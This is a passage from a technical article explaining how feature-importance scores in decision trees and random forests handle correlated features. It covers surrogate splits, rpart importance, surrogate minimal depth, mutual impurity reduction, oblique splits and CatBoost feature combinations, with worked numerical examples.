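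Spreading credit more evenly can give too much importance to a feature that has no effect. Caraker and colleagues tested a label that depended on only one of two features whose correlation was 0.9. The other feature got 6.8% of the importance in the tuned model, 7.4% in the average over seeds and 8.9% with DASH. At a correlation of 0.95, its share with DASH was 17.3%.

### Ties and groups

Another option is to give up completeness and report that two features are tied. The averages of two equally important features are almost never exactly equal, so ties need a rule. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference by its standard error, $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, and call the order unstable if the result is between −1.96 and 1.96. A tie under this rule means that the order is uncertain, and the features may still differ in importance. With five models, many pairs will be tied, and with 500,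 a tiny difference will be enough to separate them. Ties can also be awkward to report, since income may be tied with debt and debt with age even though income clearly ranks above age.

Adding up the gains of a group of correlated features avoids the question of how credit is divided among them. In the example with two nurses, the cough columns have a joint gain of 800 whichever one the tree uses. In Scornet's model, the joint gain of $X_1$ and $X_2$ is 0.323 in both trees. This also works for Shapley values if you add up the group's values for each input before taking absolute values. Otherwise, positive and negative values that cancel in the prediction would both count towards the group's importance.

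Choosing the groups is difficult. If the first feature is correlated with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third are nearly independent, any grouping will either separate correlated features or combine nearly independent ones. A clinic also can't use a group's score to decide which of two expensive blood tests in the same group it could drop.

### Conditional permutation

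To find out whether a feature adds information beyond the other features, you can change how permutation importance shuffles its values. Ordinary shuffling breaks the feature's link with both the label and the other features. Strobl and colleagues give the example of hospitals where complications after surgery and deaths are both more common, perhaps only because those hospitals treat more severe cases. Shuffling complication rates across all hospitals could make predictions of mortality worse, even if complication rates add no information about mortality once you know how ill the patients were.

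Conditional permutation importance shuffles a feature only among examples that are similar on the features correlated with it. For example, it would swap complication rates only between hospitals whose patients are about equally ill. The trained forest's splits determine which examples count as similar, so the method also works with continuous features.

This approach has a limitation when two columns are identical. Among patients with the same value in the second nurse's column, the first nurse's column is constant, so shuffling it within that group changes nothing. The same happens when the second column is shuffled, so both get a score of 0, although a model without either of them couldn't tell which patients with a fever are at risk. A low conditional score means that you could remove that feature if you kept the others, not that you could remove all the low-scoring features at once.

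### Removing correlated features and retraining

Zhou and colleagues proposed a correction in June 2026 that has the opposite effect. To score a feature, they first remove the features that are correlated with it among examples with the same label. They then train one forest with the feature and one without it, and use the difference in accuracy as its importance. A second version clusters all the features and removes the others in the scored feature's cluster. They remove the correlated features instead of shuffling them because shuffling several columns adds noise that lowers the accuracy further.

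With this method, both nurses' columns get full credit, since each is scored as if the other didn't exist. The sum of the scores is therefore no longer meaningful, and the scores can badly misrepresent a feature's own effect. In the simulation with twelve features, removing $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ would leave $X_4$ as the only source of information about them, so $X_4$ would get a high score despite its coefficient of 0. The method corrects permutation importance, not gain, and requires training two new forests for every feature.

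In data on wheat seeds, the original forest gave almost no importance to compactness, which is calculated from a seed's area and perimeter. The first version of the correction gave it a small positive score. In data on 303 heart patients, both versions raised the scores of age and sex from almost 0. Zhou and colleagues consider the higher scores for age and sex correct because medical research has linked both features to heart disease. This is weak evidence, since a feature can be medically important and still add little to the other measurements in a particular data set. Removing a feature's competitors also tends to raise its score whether or not the original score was too low, so testing the correction would require simulated data with known effects.

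## When one split stands for several inputs

Retraining without a feature's competitors shows what the feature could have contributed, but it requires new forests. The existing trees already contain some of this information, because you can check which other features could have made each split. A split usually names one feature, though several can share responsibility for its gain:

| Why several features lie behind a split | Example | Who gets the gain | Who arguably should |
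|---|---|---|---|
| Another feature would divide the examples almost identically | Two nurses record the same coughs | The column the tree used | That column, to explain the tree; both columns, to study the disease |
| Earlier splits made this one informative | A cough matters only with a fever | The symptom tested last | Both symptoms |
| The split tests a weighted sum of features (an oblique split) | 2 × temperature + 0.1 × heart rate | Each feature, often in proportion to its weight | Each feature, in proportion to its effect on the sum |
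| The split uses a column that combines others | Body mass index | The new column, or its source columns in equal parts | The source columns, in proportion to what each adds |

### Surrogate splits and adjusted agreement

Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone introduced surrogate splits in their 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees* to deal with missing values. Suppose a node tests whether patients are under 40, and one patient's age is missing. During training, the algorithm searches the other features for the split that best reproduces the two age groups. The patient follows this surrogate split instead. If the patient's value for that feature is missing too, the patient follows the next best surrogate.

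A surrogate has to beat the majority rule, which sends everyone to the larger of the two groups. Adjusted agreement measures by how much it does so:

$$\mathrm{adj}(p,q) = \frac{n_{\text{surr}} - n_{\text{maj}}}{n_{\text{total}} - n_{\text{maj}}}$$

Here $p$ is the split the tree uses and $q$ is the possible surrogate. Of the $n_{\text{total}}$ examples at the node, $n_{\text{surr}}$ go the same way under both splits and $n_{\text{maj}}$ are in the larger group.

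For example, suppose 100 examples reach a node and 60 go left. The majority rule gets 60 right and 40 wrong. A surrogate that agrees with the actual split on 90 examples avoids 30 of those 40 mistakes, so its adjusted agreement is (90 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 0.75. A perfect copy scores 1, and the algorithm discards any surrogate that scores 0 or less.

An unrelated continuous feature can score slightly above 0 by luck. If the example with its highest or lowest value is one of the 40 that go right, cutting off that single example beats the majority rule by one example. This has a probability of about 1 − 0.6², or 64%, but the resulting score is only 1/40. Some software therefore requires a surrogate to send at least two examples each way.

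### Giving surrogates a share of the gain

The R package rpart, which trains single trees, uses surrogates in its importance scores. Therneau and Atkinson (2023) explain in *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines* that a feature gets the full gain of every split the tree makes on it. For each split where the feature is a surrogate, it also gets the split's gain times its adjusted agreement. They include surrogates because two near-duplicate features would otherwise divide the importance between them, and both would look weaker than they should.

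One example is a tree that predicts whether prostate cancer progressed after surgery in 146 patients. The root split sends 61 patients with a tumor grade of 1 or 2 one way and 85 with a grade of 3 or 4 the other. A split on the Gleason grade, another rating of the tumor, puts 126 patients on the same side as the root split does, so its adjusted agreement is (126 − 85)/(146 − 85) = 0.67. As a surrogate, the Gleason grade gets that fraction of the root split's gain of 10.36, or about 7 points.

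The middle column of the next table gives the total gain from each feature's own splits, approximated from the patient counts at the nodes. The last column gives rpart's scores.

| Feature | Share of gain from its own splits | Share with surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of cells in a growth stage (G2) | 44% | 30% |
| Tumor grade | 46% | 28% |
| Gleason grade | 0% | 20% |
| DNA pattern (ploidy) | 6% | 13% |
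| Age | 4% | 7% |
| Early hormone therapy | 0% | 2% |

The Gleason grade gets a fifth of the credit in a tree that never splits on it. Splitting on it at the root would have been the second-best choice, with a gain of 8.4.

Ploidy would have been nearly as good at the root, with a gain of 7.7, but its adjusted agreement with the root split is only 0.15. Two features can predict the label about equally well and still divide the patients differently. Surrogate credit goes only to features that divide the patients the same way as the chosen split, so a feature that was nearly chosen may get little credit. This matters less for ploidy, because the tree can still use it to separate patients after splitting on tumor grade.

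### Surrogate minimal depth

Another way to use surrogates starts from a feature's position in the trees. Minimal depth is the level at which a feature first appears in a tree, counting the root as 0 and averaging over the trees. A low value means the feature is important. Seifert, Gundlach and Szymczak (2019), in *Surrogate minimal depth as an importance measure for variables in random forests*, extended the measure to count surrogates as well:

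$$\mathrm{SMD}_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\{\text{depth}(n) : X_j \text{ is the split or a surrogate at node } n \text{ of tree } t\}$$

In tree A with two identical cough columns, Fever has depth 0 and the cough column the tree splits on has depth 1. The other cough column never appears as a split, but it also gets depth 1 as a surrogate. The user sets the maximum number of surrogates per split, $s$.

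Seifert (2020), in *Application of random forest based approaches to surface-enhanced Raman scattering data*, tested ordinary and surrogate minimal depth on simulated light spectra with 1,401 measuring points. Each peak in a spectrum covers many neighboring points, so the features at those points carry much the same information. Ordinary minimal depth was the least sensitive of the four methods tested. It found only about 40% of the peaks that distinguished two groups of spectra, even when half or more of a group's spectra contained them. Seifert recommended surrogate minimal depth and Boruta, which compares features with shuffled copies of them.

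Surrogate minimal depth does not depend on the size of the gain or the strength of the agreement. A surrogate at the root counts the same whether its adjusted agreement is 0.05 or 0.95. The measure is also biased towards features with many categories, as Voges, Jarren and Seifert (2023) showed in *Exploitation of surrogate variables in random forests*. They developed two corrected measures to replace it.

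### Mutual forest impact and mutual impurity reduction

The corrected measures start from the mean adjusted agreement. To find how closely feature $j$ is related to feature $i$, you take every node in the forest that splits on $X_i$ and average the adjusted agreement of $X_j$ as a surrogate there:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{|\text{nodes}(X_i)|}\sum_{n \in \text{nodes}(X_i)} \mathrm{adj}\big(p_n^{X_i}, q_n^{X_j}\big)$$

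If $X_j$ is not among a node's surrogates, that node adds 0 to the value for $X_j$. This value can differ from $M_{ji}$, which averages over the splits on $X_j$.

Chance agreement can make this average misleading. Voges and colleagues simulated 100 examples with ten unrelated features, one of which had two categories and another 20. At splits on the feature with 20 categories, the feature with two had a mean adjusted agreement of about 0.4. To remove such effects, they shuffle every feature, grow a second forest on the shuffled data, and subtract its result. The difference is the mutual forest impact:

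$$\mathrm{MFI}_{ij} = M_{ij} - M^{\text{shuffled}}_{ij}$$

For the unrelated features it was around 0, though it still varied from one data set to the next. Mutual impurity reduction then gives each feature its own corrected gain plus part of the corrected gain of related features:

$$\mathrm{MIR}_i = \mathrm{AIR}_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \mathrm{MFI}_{ij}\,\mathrm{AIR}_j$$

where AIR is the actual impurity reduction, a feature's gain minus that of a shuffled copy. Suppose two features have corrected gains of 10 and 2 and a relation of 0.75 in both directions. Their scores are 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 11.5 and 2 + 0.75 × 10 = 9.5. The first feature had five times as much gain as the second, but its new score is only about 20% higher.

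Voges and colleagues decide which scores are high enough to count by multiplying relations from the shuffled data by shuffled values of AIR. They repeat this many times to estimate the scores expected by chance, and use those to calculate a p-value for each feature. AGSeifert's *Function reference*, the manual for the R package RFSurrogates, lists functions for all these measures.

### Which features the methods select

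Voges and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with 100 examples and 1,000 features. The label was the sum of six features, $X_1$ to $X_6$, plus a little noise. Three more features, $X_7$ to $X_9$, had no effect. Six of these nine features each had its own set of ten correlated features, with a correlation of 0.9 for $X_1$ and $X_7$, 0.6 for $X_2$ and $X_8$, and 0.3 for $X_3$ and $X_9$. The remaining 931 features were independent noise.

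These are the approximate percentages of runs in which each method selected a feature, using 5 to 20 surrogates per split:

| Feature | Corrected gain (AIR) | Mutual impurity reduction | Surrogate minimal depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 80% | 86–98% | 100% |
| Companions of $X_2$ | 25% | 60% | 80–95% |
| $X_7$ and $X_8$ (no effect) | Near 0 | Low | Nearly 100% |

Surrogate minimal depth almost always selected two features unrelated to the label. This probably happened because whenever a tree splits on one member of $X_7$'s group, the other members can be surrogates, which also count as having appeared. The eleven features together therefore appear much earlier than a single noise feature would. Mutual impurity reduction avoids most of this error because it multiplies each relation by a corrected gain, which is close to 0 for features with no effect.

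The companions of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are harder to judge. They aren't in the formula for the label and help predict it only because they are correlated with features that are. Voges and colleagues class them as relevant, so selecting them counts as a success. If you wanted only the features that determine the label, the 60% in the table would be an error rate.

The number of surrogates, $s$, also affects which features are selected. With 100 per split, mutual impurity reduction selected $X_3$ to $X_6$ less than 80% of the time and selected more of the independent noise features. Voges and colleagues recommend setting $s$ to 1–2% of the number of features in large data sets and perhaps 10% in small ones. They also warn that the method can miss an uncorrelated feature with a small effect that corrected gain would find, and suggest using both.

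A second simulation copied the correlations among 12,592 genes from breast cancer patients and made 150 of the genes differ between 100 cases and 100 controls. With more surrogates, mutual impurity reduction found more of the genes with small effects, but its selections from two data sets with the same 150 genes overlapped less. Every method's selection was enough to classify new samples without error, so the extra genes did not improve prediction. Mutual impurity reduction took 22 to 66 minutes per data set, compared with 20 seconds for corrected gain.

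They also analyzed 257 genetic variants in 32 samples from three species of wild potato. Mutual impurity reduction selected 28 variants that the corrected gain missed, but only when $s$ was at least 10% of the variants. Some of these variants distinguished samples of the same species from different countries, although the forest had not been trained to distinguish them.

### Groups of measurements in food chemistry

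Food chemists have mostly used surrogates to find groups of related measurements. *Understanding complex analytical data by a supervised correlation coefficient obtained from random forest* (Seifert, 2026) reviews several of these studies. One from 2025 predicted the country of origin of asparagus from its chemical elements, and used the mean adjusted agreement to divide the elements into five groups. Rare earth elements formed one group. In another, gallium and barium gave almost identical information about origin. A third contained aluminum and thorium, which both depend on soil acidity. Seifert suggests that this acidity could explain why these elements set Spanish and Dutch asparagus apart.

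Measurements of other substances in the same asparagus formed six groups. One group contained several compounds from the pathway plants use to make sterols. A test based on the whole pathway could be harder to cheat than one based on a single compound, since a fraudster would have to imitate all its compounds.

In a study of truffles, the groups helped identify the source of a measurement that could have come from either trehalose, a sugar, or proline, an amino acid. The measurement agreed closely with another that could come only from trehalose, so most of its useful information probably came from trehalose.

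Researchers also combined two kinds of measurement to tell organic eggs from conventional ones. Near-infrared measurement, the less accurate of the two, contributed to a group of fats but not to a group of carotenoids, the yolk's pigments. This suggests that it did worse because it can't detect carotenoids.

The groups show which measurements separate the same samples, but not why. Gallium and barium could give the same information because of the soil, the fertilizer or the plant itself. Seifert calls the mean adjusted agreement a "supervised correlation coefficient", but the labels affect it only by determining which splits the forest makes. Adjusted agreement compares the left and right groups without using the labels, so features unrelated to the label can also be closely related to each other.

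### Whether sharing credit counts it twice

Surrogate scores add up to more than the gain that the splits produced. In the example with corrected gains of 10 and 2, the total rises from 12 to 21. More generally, suppose $m$ features have a total corrected gain of $G$ and every pair has the relation $r$. A feature with gain $a_i$ then scores $a_i + r(G - a_i)$, and adding up the scores gives

$$\sum_i \mathrm{MIR}_i = G\,[1 + (m-1)r]$$

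With ten features and a relation of 0.75, the scores add up to 7.75 times the original gain, so they can't be shares of that gain. Adding them up within a group would count the same information several times. In the prostate tree, too, rpart's scores add up to more than one and a half times the gain of the splits.

A more serious objection is that the scores can be high for features the model hardly uses. For example, changing a patient's Gleason grade doesn't change the prostate tree's prediction as long as the tumor grade is known.

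Voges and colleagues share credit deliberately because they want to know which features are related to the label and to each other, so it makes sense to give near-duplicates similar scores. If $r$ is between 0 and 1, each feature's score lies between $rG$ and $G$, so no member of a closely related group can look unimportant just because the forest split on another more often. A biologist looking for genes involved in a disease would want to see all of them. By contrast, conditional permutation importance gives two identical columns a score of 0 each.

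This defense works for describing data, but not for explaining a particular model's predictions, except when a value is missing and rpart uses a surrogate to make the prediction. In the prostate data, six patients who reached the node below the root on the high-grade side had no G2 measurement, so the tree used a surrogate, ploidy, to decide where they went.

### Splits that depend on earlier ones

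Cough's gain of 800 in tree A depends on the Fever test above it, which separates out the patients for whom a cough doesn't matter, but gain-based importance assigns all 800 to Cough.

Surrogates can't correct this, because everyone at the Cough node has a fever, so a split on Fever can't reproduce the Cough split. Voges and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss interactions among several features because the forest chooses its splits greedily. They suggest combining surrogates with forests that use more complex splits. You could also credit each gain jointly to all the features tested so far, as joint contributions do for single predictions, instead of averaging over both orders of splits. In tree A, this gives 400 to {Fever} and 800 to {Fever, Cough}.

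The earlier split's credit also depends on the impurity measure. Therneau and Atkinson describe a node where 80% of the examples belong to one class. A split produces one group with 54% in that class and another with 100%. The best guess is the same class in both groups, so the split doesn't reduce errors, and a gain based on errors would be 0. The Gini index falls from 0.32 to an average of 0.22, so the split gets credit for putting all the uncertain cases in one group, where later splits can sort them.

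### Oblique splits

An oblique split tests whether a weighted sum of features is at or below a threshold:

$$\sum_j w_j x_j \le c$$

Breiman's 2001 paper on random forests already included experiments with random weighted sums. A simple way to assign the gain is to divide it in proportion to the absolute weights:

$$\text{credit}_j = \text{gain} \times \frac{|w_j|}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

In tree A's data, the single test Fever + Cough ≤ 1.5 separates the patients with both symptoms from everyone else. This split removes all 1,200 of the variance, and each symptom gets 600, the same as its average over both orders of ordinary splits.

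However, other weights produce the same split. With a weight of 0.1 for Fever, 1 for Cough and a threshold of 1.05, still only patients with both symptoms exceed the threshold, but Fever now gets 109 points and Cough 1,091.

The weights also depend on the units. In the sum 2 × temperature + 0.1 × heart rate, temperature has 95% of the total weight if it is measured in degrees Celsius. In Fahrenheit, the equivalent weight is 1.11 and the share falls to 92%. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation removes this dependence. If the standard deviation is 0.8 °C for temperature and 16 beats per minute for heart rate, both scaled weights are 1.6 and each feature gets half the credit.

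Correlated features make the weights even less reliable. Suppose both nurses' cough columns are available. Many sets of weights give the same sum, Cough + Fever, but divide the credit differently:

| Weights (first cough column, second cough column, Fever) | Credit by absolute weight | Credit by covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 50%, 0%, 50% | 50%, 0%, 50% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 25%, 25%, 50% | 25%, 25%, 50% |
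| 2, −1, 1 | 50%, 25%, 25% | 100%, −50%, 50% |

In the last row, the two cough weights partly cancel in the sum but not in their absolute values, so Fever's share is halved even though its role hasn't changed. The last column uses a different rule. If $z$ is the weighted sum, feature $j$ gets the share

$$\frac{w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, z)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

These shares always add up to 1. In every row, fever gets half and the two cough columns together get the other half. The rule doesn't determine how to divide that half between the columns, and it can give one of them a negative share, so it is best to report only their total.

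Nearly identical columns cause a similar problem when the algorithm estimates the weights from data. In a linear regression with two features, a correlation of 0.9 between them makes the variance of each estimated weight about five times what it would be with no correlation. Algorithms that draw the weights at random avoid this, but the sum they select may include a useless feature, which then gets credit in proportion to its weight.

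### Columns that combine other columns

Sometimes an analyst combines columns before training, for example by computing body mass index as weight divided by height squared. The software treats the index like any other feature and credits it with the full gain of its splits, because nothing in the table shows that it depends on weight and height. If weight is also a column, each split can use either one. To find out how weight affects a prediction, you have to change the weight, recalculate the index and run the model again.

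CatBoost can create combinations itself, so it knows which columns each one contains. A feature's total is the score from its own splits plus its equal share of every combination it belongs to:

$$\text{total}_j = \text{own}_j + \sum_{i\,:\,j \in C_i} \frac{\text{score}(C_i)}{|C_i|}$$

where $C_i$ is a combination and $|C_i|$ is the number of features in it. Suppose region scores 12 on its own, region with occupation scores 20, and region with occupation and employer scores 9. Region's total is 12 + 20/2 + 9/3 = 25.

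Dividing credit equally is reasonable if the features matter only together, as in exclusive-or. For tree B's data, a column with one category for each combination of symptoms could account for the entire variance of 1,425. Dividing this equally gives each symptom 712.5, but averaging the credit from ordinary splits over their two possible orders gives Fever 600 and Cough 825. Equal division would also give a useless feature as much credit as a useful one it was combined with.

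CatBoost's documentation describes another output, InternalFeatureImportance, which scores feature combinations as well as the original features. A combination's high score can still come mostly from one of its features. Combining two features with 10 and 20 categories can also produce up to 200 categories, which gives the combination more chances to fit noise than either feature has alone.
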